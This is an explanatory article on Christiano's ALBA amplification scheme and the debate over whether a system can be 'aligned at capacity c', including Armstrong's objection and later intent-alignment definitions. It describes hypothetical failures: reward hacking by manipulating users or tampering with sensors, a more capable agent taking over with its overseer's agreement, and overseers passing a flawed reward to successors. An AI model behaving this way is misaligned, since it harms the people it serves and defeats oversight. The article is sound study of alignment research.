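# Whether an AI system can be aligned at a given capability level

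## What "aligned at capacity c" meant in Christiano's 2016 proposal

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", as Leike and colleagues put it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In 2016, Paul Christiano, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed building powerful AI in small steps, with each system helping to train a slightly stronger one. He argued that every system in the series would be "aligned at capacity c", a more specific notion that means aligned at a stated level of capability.

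Stuart Armstrong replied in 2017 that alignment can't be defined without saying how capable the system is. Christiano later took the view that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whatever its competence. Others hold that a system is always aligned relative to the set of options it can reach. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who uses a weaker system to train a stronger one needs some reason to expect the weaker system's good behaviour to carry over.

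### Policies, rewards and capacity

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy, for example, takes a board position and returns a move. In reinforcement learning, the family of training methods Christiano had in mind, developers supply a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the score tends to rise.

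The reward function for Go is easy to write, since a few lines of code can check who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that most useful tasks have no such check. Nobody can compute a score for a good economic policy, and waiting years to see how the economy grew gives a learner very little feedback. Developers then tend to use a proxy reward, a measurable objective that only approximates what they want. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction standing in for long-term benefit to society. Satisfaction may track benefit well enough in ordinary use, but an agent that maximises the ratings may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

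How much a proxy misleads depends partly on how strong the learner is. A program too weak to model its users will not discover how to manipulate them, but a stronger one with the same reward function might. Christiano calls this strength capacity, written c. In his scheme, developers can set it by limiting, for example, the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of computing power.

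Ajeya Cotra described the resulting trade-off in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's approach. A developer can give a system a broad objective, reward it for the eventual consequences of its actions, and let it find strategies no human would think of. But even if the objective is almost right, the strategy that best satisfies it may be disastrous. Narrower methods train the system to copy an expert, or reward each choice according to how reasonable a person judges it to be. They lower the risk considerably but keep the system close to what humans already know how to do. Christiano wanted to combine the safety of the narrow methods with the power of the broad ones.

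### The procedure

Christiano described his answer, ALBA ("algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization"), in a February 2016 blog post. ALBA produces two interleaved series of systems: fast learners (A1, A2, A3 and so on) and slow overseers (B0, B1, B2 and so on). An overseer is any person or system whose evaluations train another system.

1. The series starts with B0, a human.
2. The developers choose a low capacity setting, c1, and train a learner A1 within that limit. B0 evaluates what A1 does and supplies the rewards.
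3. The developers build B1 by running A1 for much longer and giving it external memory and tools. B1 is slow and expensive, but it should make better decisions than A1 makes at speed.
4. B1 now takes over as overseer. The developers raise the limit to c2 and train A2 on B1's rewards, then build B2 out of A2, and continue until the newest learner is as capable as their algorithms allow.

In general, An learns from the rewards of Bn−1, and Bn is An with more time and better equipment. The step from An to Bn is now called amplification, because it turns a weaker system into a stronger but slower one. Distillation is the step from the slow Bn−1 to a fast An that has learned its judgement.

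Christiano also wrote code to specify exactly how the scheme would run. The repository, *alba* by paulfchristiano, gives some idea of what "external memory and tools" could mean. In the code, an agent works on a problem by issuing short text commands. One command opens a stored message, another starts a new agent on a question and returns its answer, and a third sends the final reply. Each command requires only a small decision, but by issuing many commands and passing questions to one another, many agents can handle a problem too large for any one of them to take in at once.

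The "approval" in ALBA's name refers to how each learner is rewarded. It tries to get the best immediate evaluation of its current action, rather than planning for total future reward. If a chess move sacrifices a piece for an advantage ten moves later, the learner will choose it only if the overseer can already see that the move is good. Foresight therefore has to come from the overseer, which is one reason the overseers must keep improving. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes approval-based amplification from imitative amplification, in which the model learns to reproduce the amplified system's answers. ALBA is closer to the approval-based kind, although Christiano's code leaves a slot for a learning algorithm that would combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

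Cotra compared the general pattern to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves quickly. A slow search procedure runs the network many times and finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choices, and the cycle repeats with the improved network until it stops improving. The search corresponds to Bn and the network to An.

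One important difference is that Go has rules that settle who won, so a program that drifts into bad habits loses games. Christiano and colleagues noted that their later version of amplification has no such external objective to guide learning. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human and the systems built on the human's judgement do their work. ALBA also lacks an external objective, so Christiano needed an argument that the judgement stays good throughout the series.

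### The definition

Christiano's 2016 proposal defines a system as aligned at capacity c if it serves its user as well as an optimally motivated system of capacity c would with the same information.

The definition compares a system of capacity c with an imagined, optimally motivated system of the same capacity, which wants only what is good for the user. Suppose a travel assistant of modest ability overlooks a cheap route with two awkward connections. If a perfectly well-meaning assistant of the same ability would also have overlooked it, the mistake does not count against the assistant's alignment, even though the user pays too much. If the assistant instead finds the cheap route but books a more expensive one because the airline pays a commission, the definition treats this as a failure of alignment, because the well-meaning assistant would have booked the cheap route.

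The condition of equal information keeps the benchmark from using facts that the real assistant had no way of knowing. Suppose the traveller has a severe nut allergy and has never mentioned it. An assistant that orders an unsuitable meal has served the traveller badly, but good motives alone would not have revealed the allergy. Without the condition, hardly any system would pass. If the allergy appears in an email that the assistant has read, however, the benchmark has that email too, and an assistant that ignores it fails whenever a well-meaning system of capacity c would have noticed. For ALBA, the condition matters most at the bottom of the series, where a weak learner knows little about what its user values. To count as aligned, such a learner has to make good use of what it knows, but it does not need a complete theory of human values.

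As worded, the definition sets a minimum for how much a system must do for its user. A very capable system that did no more than a weak, well-meaning assistant could do would be aligned at a low capacity but not at a high one. A claim that a system is "aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies c.

### How the lemmas carry alignment up the series

Christiano divided the argument into two smaller claims, one for each kind of step.

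According to the Oversight Lemma, if the overseer Bn−1 is aligned at capacity cn, then the learner An, trained on the overseer's rewards under the limit cn, is also aligned at capacity cn. The reasoning is that the overseer is capable enough to recognise good and bad behaviour in a learner held to that limit and to reward it accordingly. If the overseer's goals also match the user's, a learner of this capacity can pursue those rewards without harming the user.

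According to the Bootstrapping Lemma, which covers amplification, if An is aligned at capacity cn, then Bn, built by giving An more time, memory and tools, is aligned at the higher capacity cn+1. The idea is that a long piece of work consists of many short ones. If An serves the user in each short piece, the whole should serve the user too, and more ably, because much more thinking has gone into it. Cotra gave a similar reason for hope in her summary: when a human delegates parts of a job to many copies of a trained assistant, each copy still makes each decision as a human assistant would.

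With the two lemmas in hand the argument is a mathematical induction, in which a claim holds for the first member of a series and passes from each member to the next:

- B0 is the human, whom the argument takes to be aligned at c1.
- By the Oversight Lemma, A1 is aligned at c1.
- By the Bootstrapping Lemma, B1 is aligned at c2.
- By the Oversight Lemma, A2 is aligned at c2.
- The same two moves repeat until they reach the last learner, AN, which is aligned at cN.

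The human never has to evaluate AN directly, and AN may do things that no person could judge. The argument that AN is aligned depends on BN−1 being aligned, which depends on AN−1 being aligned, and so on down to B0. This argument relies on the two lemmas, and critics have disputed both.

In the slides for a January 2017 talk, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano listed the work still to do. Two items closely match the lemmas: an expert must be able to train a weaker agent, and a human with an agent and extra time must outperform the agent alone "while remaining aligned". He also listed robust learning, which concerns how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

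### Why the argument needs the index

The argument depends on several things that would be lost if it were simplified to "A1 is aligned, so B1 is aligned," with no mention of capacity.

The Oversight Lemma is plausible only for a learner that the overseer is able to supervise. A human's rewards may be an adequate guide for A1 at capacity c1. If the developers kept the same rewards but removed the capacity limit, the learner might find behaviour that the human would reward by mistake, which is the proxy problem again. The lemma therefore applies to A1 only at c1, and does not justify running the same training with a hundred times the computing power. Before each increase, the developers need an overseer who can supervise the more capable learner.

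The index also records progress in capability. If amplification produced a B1 that was well-meaning but no more capable than A1, it would satisfy a lemma about alignment alone, and the series would go on forever without becoming more capable. The Bootstrapping Lemma asserts alignment at cn+1, which means that the system serves its user as well as a more capable helper would. The slides show that this mattered to Christiano because he wanted to take whatever AI system actually works and produce an "aligned analog" that was nearly as efficient, using a method that would keep working as the underlying techniques improved. If the aligned version were much weaker, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

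Finally, the index lets one standard apply to systems of very different capacity. Without it, A1 would fall far short of a perfectly motivated superintelligence, and a defender of the scheme could not say that A1 had turned out well. With the index, A1 can fully pass the test for its own capacity, and AN can pass a much harder one. Armstrong's objection also concerns this point, since the induction assumes that a system can keep the same good property while its capacity rises.

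### Fuzzy concepts

Christiano did not present this as a proof. He warned in the 2016 post that capacity and alignment were both fuzzy concepts, and he hoped that someone would eventually find a clean formal framework for stating the argument. In his notes on the code, he described ALBA as theoretical, with "a number of deal-breaking problems", and added that it would definitely not be aligned if anyone used it with powerful AI. He wrote that in the long term either these problems would be solved or it would become clear that ALBA was unworkable.

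Capacity is vague when systems have different strengths. If one system is better at mathematics and another at reading people, neither ranks above the other, although the notation c1, c2, c3 suggests that each system is more capable than the one before. By 2017 Christiano himself was picturing capability as a partial ordering, in which many pairs of systems have no ranking. Alignment is even harder to define precisely, because its definition relies on an "optimally motivated" system that nobody has described formally.

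A critic argued in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that the formal framework was a long way off, because analysing amplification would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model of that sort would fit. Christiano replied that he thought the pieces could be analysed with cruder ideas, such as the amount of optimisation a system can apply. He did not expect a formal argument for amplification, and was aiming for one that rested on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence for them. This was much less ambitious than the clean framework he had hoped for in 2016.

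In 2017 Christiano restated the scheme as a general strategy. ALBA was one way to carry it out, and a human consulting many copies of the learner was an example of the amplification step. Cotra, in her summary, named the alternation of the two steps "iterated distillation and amplification". In 2018 Christiano and colleagues experimented with a version in which the learner predicts the amplified system's answers, and they left training on rewards to future work.

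## The objection that alignment cannot be defined apart from capacity

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to ALBA in a 2017 post, *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?*. He thought the proposal was good in practice but objected to the theory. ALBA is meant to make an aligned agent more capable while keeping it aligned. Armstrong could not see what it meant for the more capable agent to still be aligned, because he did not think alignment made sense apart from capacity.

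### The argument

Suppose a reward function r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. The human, B0, trains A1 on a reward meant to capture human happiness, and ALBA then proceeds up the series as usual. Armstrong argued that, assuming the humans are unimaginative and do not look for extreme test cases, the best anyone can hope for is that the successive rewards settle on r.

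This scenario assumes that nearly everything in ALBA works as intended. No learner misunderstands its reward, no overseer corrupts that reward, and no agent deceives another. Eventually, however, some agent An is powerful enough to overwhelm the system. It takes over with the full agreement of its overseer Bn−1, because the two share an objective. An then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody had considered when they judged r to be right, and maximises r there, probably with disastrous results for humans.

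Armstrong then asked at what point the agents went out of alignment. One candidate is An, since it does the damage. But A1 had the same reward and would have done the same with the same power, so in another sense the misalignment began with A1. He added that in "another interesting sense" it began with B0, the human. One commenter asked whether people are aligned with human happiness only while they have little power. If so, even the first premise of Christiano's induction, that the human is aligned at c1, is little evidence of how good the human's judgement would be at a much higher capacity.

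In Armstrong's story, the agents' goals never change, though a change in goals is the usual explanation for an agent that turns bad. The developers could confirm that every agent in the series pursues r and still end up with a catastrophe.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a system chooses one of five public measures. Its proxy reward is how content people say they are, and the true value of a measure is how much good it does them.

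| Option | True value | Proxy reward | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair the parks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shorten commutes | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cure a common illness | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Drug everyone into contentment | −100 | 50 | 4 |

At capacity 1 the system can only do nothing or repair the parks, and each further level adds one option. A system that maximises the proxy repairs the parks at level 1, shortens commutes at level 2 and cures the illness at level 3. These are the best choices available at those levels, but at level 4 it drugs the population, which is the worst.

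The proxy is already wrong at level 3, where it overrates the cure by one point. This does no harm, because the cure is still the best option and still scores highest. A developer who watched only the system's choices would see no mistakes in the first three levels and would have no sign of what happens at the fourth.

Christiano's 2016 benchmark for alignment is a well-meaning system of the same capacity. At level 3, both this system and the proxy maximiser cure the illness, so the proxy maximiser is aligned at capacity 3. At level 4, the well-meaning system recognises that drugging people would be terrible and still cures the illness. The proxy maximiser falls 106 points short of it, so it is not aligned at capacity 4.

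The system lost its alignment by becoming more capable. At level 4, it is no longer aligned at capacity 3. The definition sets a minimum, and a system that causes a loss of 100 serves its user worse than a well-meaning helper of any capacity in the example.

The comparison above gives both systems equal information, and assumes this is enough to tell them that people would be worse off drugged. If nothing in their information suggested this, a well-meaning system might make the same mistake as the proxy maximiser, which would then pass the test while doing enormous harm. But a well-meaning system might instead notice that the drug is unlike anything it has dealt with before, and ask first. Which it would do depends on what having good motives involves in unfamiliar situations, and the 2016 definition does not specify this.

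### Incoherent or only fragile?

The example is not contradictory. A ladder that holds one person and breaks under two has a definite load limit, and the idea of its strength still makes sense. Similarly, "aligned at 3 and misaligned at 4" is a clear statement about two systems that share a reward and differ in what they can do. The example shows that alignment can be fragile, and that good behaviour at one level may be no evidence about behaviour at the next.

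Christiano also grants much of what Armstrong wanted, since his phrase already includes a capacity. The rest of the objection concerns the move from one level to the next. "Aligned at c3" and "aligned at c4" are different properties, and a system can have one without the other. The induction therefore needs a reason why the first should lead to the second, beyond the use of the word "aligned" for both.

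The definition can also be used to answer Armstrong's question about who went wrong first. Suppose ALBA runs through the example and every overseer passes on the same proxy. A1, A2 and A3 all choose well. The developers then amplify A3 into B3, which is capable enough to consider the drug and uses the proxy to score it at 50. A well-meaning overseer of that capacity would have scored the drug far lower, so B3 is the first system to fall short, although it only evaluates and no one has come to harm yet. A4 merely acts on what B3 taught it. The failure occurred in the amplification step, which should have produced a B3 aligned at c4 according to the Bootstrapping Lemma.

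This identifies the failure but doesn't make it easier to foresee. A3 did well because of its reward and because it couldn't reach the drug. Amplification let it reach the drug without changing the reward. Another commenter compared this to the principle that "ought implies can", since a rule that picks the right action among the possible ones isn't guaranteed to do so once other actions become possible.

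So far, the objection shows that alignment at a given capability level can be fragile. To show that the notion is incoherent, Armstrong would need a case in which the definition doesn't determine whether the system is aligned, for instance because the drug has no true value. The example stipulates a value of −100, so this problem doesn't arise. His later work bears on whether that stipulation is justified.

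### What the commenters replied

Some readers thought that Armstrong had misdescribed r. One argued that a reward that is right only in the cases people envisaged was never aligned, and that more capacity changes nothing if the reward matches the underlying values. The same reader asked why anyone would not make r right in general. On this view, the proxy in the example was misaligned from the start, because the 50 was there even when no system could act on it.

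The reply is internally consistent, and it fits Armstrong's remark that in one sense the trouble began at A1. But it sets a standard that a weak learner could hardly meet. Before training the first learner, someone would have to make every reward correct for every option that any future system might find. Christiano introduced the capacity index partly to avoid that demand. Another commenter pointed out that more capacity might mean that an agent observes more of the world, or that it computes more from the same observations, and that either change could alter what the reward function returns. A fully aligned reward would have to stay correct through all such changes.

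One commenter gave a more detailed defence, arguing that Armstrong had misunderstood ALBA. The commenter said that in the original scheme, the amplified system is supposed to give better feedback than the human could, by considering more consequences, handling more complex decisions and spending more effort on introspection. The rewards should therefore improve with each round and gradually cover stranger circumstances, rather than settle on r.

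In the example, this would mean that B3 examines the drug more closely and revises its score before A4 can use it. The cure has a proxy reward of 7, so A4 will choose it if B3 gives the drug any score below 7, even one far from the exact figure of −100. But B3 does have to revise the score in the right direction, and the commenter acknowledged that there was no general definition of a "better" decision and that the best anyone could do was to look at an amplification process and judge that it ought to do better.

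Armstrong answered that this was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice, which was why he had called the scheme better in practice than in theory. He would use it to try to formalise how preferences extend to new settings. The commenter did not understand the distinction, since improving the rewards was what ALBA was meant to do in theory. Armstrong maintained that the theory depended on the idea of being "aligned at a certain capacity", which he said made little sense.

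The same commenter also pointed out that ALBA's learners seek only immediate approval and rely on the overseer for foresight. If the rewards settle on an r that is reliable only in ordinary circumstances, the learner should be incompetent in other circumstances, because its overseer is, and so it would be unable to take over the world.

How much immediate feedback helps depends on how r fails. If the overseer cannot evaluate strange actions, its scores for them are close to noise, and a learner that follows them will flounder. In Armstrong's scenario, the overseer understands strange circumstances well but evaluates them by the wrong standard. It can see that an action leads, many steps later, to a drugged and contented population, and it scores the action highly for that reason. A learner that cares only about the next reward will then take the action. Immediate feedback prevents the learner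 from planning a catastrophe by itself, but it does not protect against an overseer that plans one.

Another commenter was more pessimistic than Armstrong. This person expected that the chosen reward would, by default, conflict with human interests in ways people would notice only once the effects arrived. When people objected, the system would switch to the most similar plan they had not yet ruled out. Some of the effects might also change what people value, so the commenter thought keeping a human in the loop would offer only superficial protection.

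Christiano answered mainly by recasting alignment as trying to do what the user wants. He argued that an agent with that motive would not knowingly pass on such an r. He also remarked that a trained system may be harmless on familiar inputs but "generalize catastrophically to unseen situations". Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection.

This narrows the objection considerably. Whether a system generalises well is a question about training methods and evidence, and a system can generalise badly even if the concept of alignment is sound. Christiano suggested that the difficulty was the general problem of making machine learning reliable, which could arise even with a correct reward, and that it could be separated from the problem ALBA addressed, which was designing rewards. Armstrong disagreed. He said that ALBA was needlessly complicated if the reward function had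 no problem, and that something like ALBA might help to fix the reward function if it did.

On this last point the example supports Armstrong. Its learner finds the highest-scoring option at every level, so more reliable learning would not help, because the reward itself stops being a guide to what people want. But the opposite failure also occurs. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Reaching the coin was the correct objective, but the agents had learned something else that had always coincided with it.

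### Model splintering

Armstrong spent much of the following years studying what the two failures have in common. *Concept Extrapolation*, which he wrote with Franklin and colleagues, argues that most human concepts refer to a collection of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Heart surgery made it possible to stop the heart without either following. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

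They use the term model splintering for cases where the world, or an agent's picture of it, changes so much that the old concepts no longer fit. When the concept is part of a goal or a reward, they call it value splintering, and they list a change in the agent's capabilities among its causes. In one of their examples, an AI must lower carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. A lower reading means less carbon dioxide in the air until the AI becomes able to tamper with the sensors, because it can then lower the reading without removing any of the gas.

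The link to the dispute over ALBA is clearest in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan. Armstrong suggests thinking of an increase in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in an agent's model of the world. If the model changes while the goals keep their original naive definition, he expects things to go "hideously wrong". He gives the example of an AI that sees pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on the happy pictures. At first it has no need to distinguish the smile from the word. Then it becomes able to change the text and can put "happy" on an unsmiling face.

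Armstrong's formal version makes the ambiguity exact. A model consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A more capable agent moves to a richer model, with more features and a larger set of environments E\*. Some of the environments in E\* are more detailed versions of old ones, and a map q takes each of these back to the old environment by dropping the extra detail. If R is the old reward, a candidate R\* for the new one has to agree with it wherever the old one applied:

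R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)), for every e\* that q takes back to an environment in E.

The equation does not constrain R\* in entirely new environments. Rewarding smiles or the word "happy" would both satisfy it. The reward has splintered when several simple and natural candidates fit the old environments but disagree in the new ones. In the example with five options, "do people good" and "make people say they are content" differ by at most one point on everything a level-3 system can do, but by 150 points on the drug.

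Armstrong's remedy, which he calls concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. An agent would detect that features which used to occur together no longer do, and would generate several candidates for what its reward might now mean. In July 2022 Armstrong published a benchmark for this task, based on the happy and sad images. He told AXRP that his team began with image classification because it seemed easiest, and that ordinary training methods turned out to work. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about ALBA, because a classifier given new pictures has not gained new capabilities, and no one is relying on it to supervise a stronger successor.

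One result from the image work bears on capacity. If the training images show only a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, although each curve of each digit would distinguish the two kinds of image equally well. Which distinctions are worth making depends on which features later vary independently, and the agent learns this from new, unlabelled data. This is a problem for developers about to raise a capacity limit, since they may not know which ambiguities in the reward matter until a more capable system has a model in which they appear.

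Armstrong himself applied the idea to amplification. He wrote that scaling up an AI also changes the set of environments in which it operates, and that developers can ask whether goals that used to be safe have become dangerous. This turns the 2017 objection into something like a test to run between rounds. In the example, developers would compare the candidates before raising the limit from 3 to 4, find that their scores for the drug differ greatly, and stop to ask. A system that scored each option by the lowest value any candidate gave it would give the drug −100 and the cure 6, so it would choose the cure. Both safeguards fail if "do people good" is missing from the list of candidates.

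A critic of the formal version doubted that it described a single problem. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will misclassify white cats even though its own model has not changed. He argued that a learning system causes its own splintering, whereas unfamiliar inputs come from outside it. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies worked for both, and the critic answered that it matters for prevention. Both happen in the 2017 scenario, where An acquires new powers and then uses them to create the unfamiliar world. A capacity limit would prevent both for as long as the developers keep it in place.

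### Whether there is a right answer to extrapolate to

All of this assumes that some ways of extending a value are better than others. Armstrong does not believe there is a "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. People have fragments of preferences, which formed in particular environments and often conflict. He concluded in the AXRP interview that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He sounded more confident in his reading guide, *concept extrapolation key posts*, where he wrote that one of his posts shows concept extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AIs.

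Here the charge of incoherence is stronger than it was in 2017. If people's values do not settle how good an entirely new kind of outcome would be, the true-value column has a gap, and there may be no fact about what an optimally motivated system of capacity 4 would choose. But suppose every acceptable way of extending human values puts the drug somewhere between −100 and −20. The drug's exact value is then unsettled, but the cure is better under every extension, so the definition still determines the choice. "Aligned at capacity 4" loses its meaning for that choice only if some acceptable extensions put the drug above the cure. The notion may therefore be coherent for some decisions and not for others, and problems are more likely at higher capacities, where more of the options are unlike anything people have judged before.

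Armstrong's favourite precedent is the extension of "all men are created equal" to women. The men who wrote those words did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks one can follow a fairly straight line from the words to the suffragettes. Filan pressed him on harder cases, such as someone who wants a high bank balance now. On one extrapolation this preference continues, and on another it reverses once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. No compromise satisfies both. Armstrong replied that without evidence for such a reversal one should ignore it, as people ignore equally arbitrary hypotheses in science. That answers the blockchain case, because the blockchain's length has no bearing on what anyone wants from their money. It helps less with the drug, which differs from every earlier option in ways that people care about a great deal.

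Filan also asked about corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct a system that has misunderstood what they wanted. Armstrong answered that corrigibility is also an extrapolated concept, because people know what a well-intentioned assistant is like from human examples and would have to extend that idea to a superhuman AI. If he is right, developers cannot avoid the problem by asking a system only to be helpful, because a very capable system might find actions that people can no longer judge as helpful or unhelpful from the human examples.

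## The view that alignment is a matter of what a system tries to do

Christiano replied to Armstrong in the comments under the 2017 post. He agreed that questioning his abstractions was reasonable, and said they were a likely place for his entire approach to break down. But he thought "aligned at capacity c" had at least a superficially plausible meaning, as a description of an agent that is doing its best to do what people want. He had intended the phrase to mean that, for every input, the system tries to do what its users want and has competence c.

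He argued that Armstrong's objection fails on this reading. In Armstrong's story, the reward r fits human happiness only in familiar circumstances. Suppose humans can clearly see that maximising r would be worse for them than staying in meaningful control. An agent that hands r to its successor anyway already appears not to be trying to do what they want. Alignment therefore fails at the handover, although the disaster comes later, when some successor is powerful enough to act on r.

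The agent doesn't need to know the correct reward for every strange circumstance, and Armstrong doubts that there is one. It only needs to recognise that leaving people in charge is better than letting the future depend on r.

Christiano accepted that an agent might pass on r despite trying. It might not know how to tell its successor to leave humans in control, it might be worse than a human at something important, or it might generalise in a way nobody intended. He thought these problems should be considered one by one and were not decisive objections to the concept of trying.

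### How the verdicts change

The 2016 definition is based on a comparison of results and the 2017 reading on the motive itself, so the two can give different answers about the same system. In the example of the five public measures, the contentment maximiser cured an illness at capacity 3 and drugged everyone at capacity 4. The table below includes it alongside two systems that aim to help.

| System | What it does at capacity 4 | 2016 definition | Trying to do what people want |
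|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only at reported contentment | Drugs everyone | Aligned at 3, not at 4 | Not aligned at 3 or 4 |
| Aims to help, and foresees that people would object to the drug | Cures the illness | Aligned at 3 and 4 | Aligned at 3 and 4 |
| Aims to help, but does not foresee the objection | Drugs everyone by mistake | Aligned at 3, not at 4 | Aligned at 3 and 4 |

On this view, the system that aims only at contentment was never aligned, so it cannot lose its alignment by becoming more capable. It cured the illness to improve the survey results. This fits Armstrong's remark that in one sense the trouble started with A1. If A1 pursued r for its own sake, it was misaligned even while it was harmless. If it pursued what people want and used r as its best description of that, it was aligned, and it would have had a reason to drop r on learning that r no longer matched what people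 want.

Because the test requires alignment "for every input", a system can fail it at capacity 3 over a drug that it can't discover at that capacity. Somebody could give it the formula and ask whether to use the drug, and it fails if it would say yes because the survey results would improve. Christiano stressed that he had not meant "aligned for everyday inputs", and he left open whether anyone could achieve the stronger property. An observer might also be unable to tell the contentment maximiser from the real helpers, because nobody can try every input and they all choose the same measures on ordinary ones.

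On the new reading, the blundering helper counts as aligned even though it does exactly as much harm as the contentment maximiser, provided it was sincerely trying to help and had no reason to suspect that people would object. A developer who knows that a system is aligned in this sense therefore knows little about its results without also knowing how competent it is. Christiano's phrase still includes c, but c now measures only skill.

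### Good enough to use, and clear enough to formalise

Christiano suggested that anyone attacking the abstraction should focus on whether the intuitive concept of trying was good enough to make the argument for ALBA, and whether the concept was internally coherent and could perhaps be made formal.

The induction requires alignment in this sense to pass from each system to the next. An overseer that is trying to help its users will try to train a learner that also helps them, and will look for ways to avoid passing on a harmful objective. This gives the motive some tendency to persist, which the 2016 comparison of results did not provide by itself. But an overseer can try and fail, so each step also requires enough competence to succeed, and the induction still depends on c.

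Formalising the concept has proved harder. In a later discussion, Wei Dai, who debated these proposals with Christiano at length, suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that unlimited computing power removes most of the difficulties he wanted the word "alignment" to cover. For example, an AI may misunderstand people because its model of them is crude, a problem that unlimited computing power would remove but that matters a great deal in practice.

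He proposed a separate term, "asymptotically aligned", for a system that would make the best decisions by its operator's preferences if it had infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator. This definition depends on a notion of preferences that he left undefined. It also doesn't cover how a system behaves at any finite capacity, which a developer would want to know before raising c from one level to the next.

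Christiano admitted that he had no formal definition of alignment, and said he would happily adopt someone else's. He thought more precise definitions were useful but less urgent than progress on the problem, and would be easier to write afterwards. Dai replied that vagueness in such a central term was a serious problem. If Christiano announced that an approach could achieve alignment, and readers took the word to cover more than he meant, the result could be bad policy. Dai added that the vagueness also made it hard for other researchers to contribute.

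### Why "benign" might be more useful

In his 2017 reply, Christiano remarked in an aside that "benign", though still extremely informal, was more likely to be a useful concept than "aligned at capacity c". Roughly, a benign system isn't working against its user's interests. This is a weaker requirement than doing its best for the user, and a calculator can meet it without trying to help anybody.

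In a later discussion, he explained why he wanted such a term. "Trying" suits a coherent system, one that can be described as pursuing a single thing. For systems that pursue several things at once, or that don't resemble goal-seekers at all, he preferred to say that the system, or each of its parts, was benign. The distinction matters for amplification, because a single copy of a learner, working on a fragment of a task, may have too little information about the user to be described as trying to help. It may still be possible to say that none of the copies is working against the user.

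Harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, for instance when one copy carries out an instruction whose purpose it can't see. "Benign" is easier to apply to the parts, but we still need an argument about the system they make up.

### The 2018 definition

Christiano developed the idea in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, which he published in April 2018 after he and Dai discussed his use of the word. He defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest for an employer. Giving the assistant more knowledge or ability would make them a better assistant but would not make them more aligned.

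The post lists several mistakes an aligned system can make. It can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or notice the side effect without knowing that H would mind. It can also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This last mistake matters for ALBA, in which every overseer helps to build a successor. An overseer with perfect motives could still build an unaligned successor, so alignment in the 2018 sense doesn't pass down the series automatically.

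Christiano also distinguished between two readings of "what H wants", which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H actually prefers oranges. Christiano counted A as aligned because he meant the *de dicto* reading, under which A only has to be trying to do whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. Under the *de re* reading, A would have to be trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges.

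His definition leaves out much that others consider part of the problem, including working out what humans want and solving the philosophical questions this raises. In an exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano described some hard cases. In one, someone credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in when its users would, on reflection, have wanted it to refuse. In another, the AI runs simulations without understanding consciousness and causes suffering on a catastrophic scale. Under Christiano's definition, these are errors of judgement rather than failures of alignment, however terrible the results, if the AI was trying to do what its users wanted.

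MIRI had also used "alignment" for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well, and Dai thought this broader meaning had priority. Christiano answered that almost all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower meaning. Christiano had previously called his subject "AI control", and switched after Bensinger recommended "alignment" in an email discussion. He later settled on "intent alignment", which makes it clearer that the term is about motives.

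He acknowledged that the definition was extremely imprecise and that it was unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. A system may not try to do what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Developers using ALBA therefore can't establish a learner's motive just by inspecting the rewards its overseer gave it.

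### Separating motivation from competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the definition in an influential comment. He read Christiano as dividing the problem into getting a system to try to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. This differs from a common division, which is to define the behaviour people want and then build a system that optimises for it.

Shah thought that defining alignment by what a system tries to do isolated the most urgent part of the problem. A well-meaning system could still make mistakes, but he considered these much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He noted one exception, an aligned system that builds an unaligned successor. People also often sincerely try to help one another, so there are examples of good motivation to learn from. But Shah could not imagine a person who knew how to derive the optimal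 behaviour for someone else's goals, let alone carry it out.

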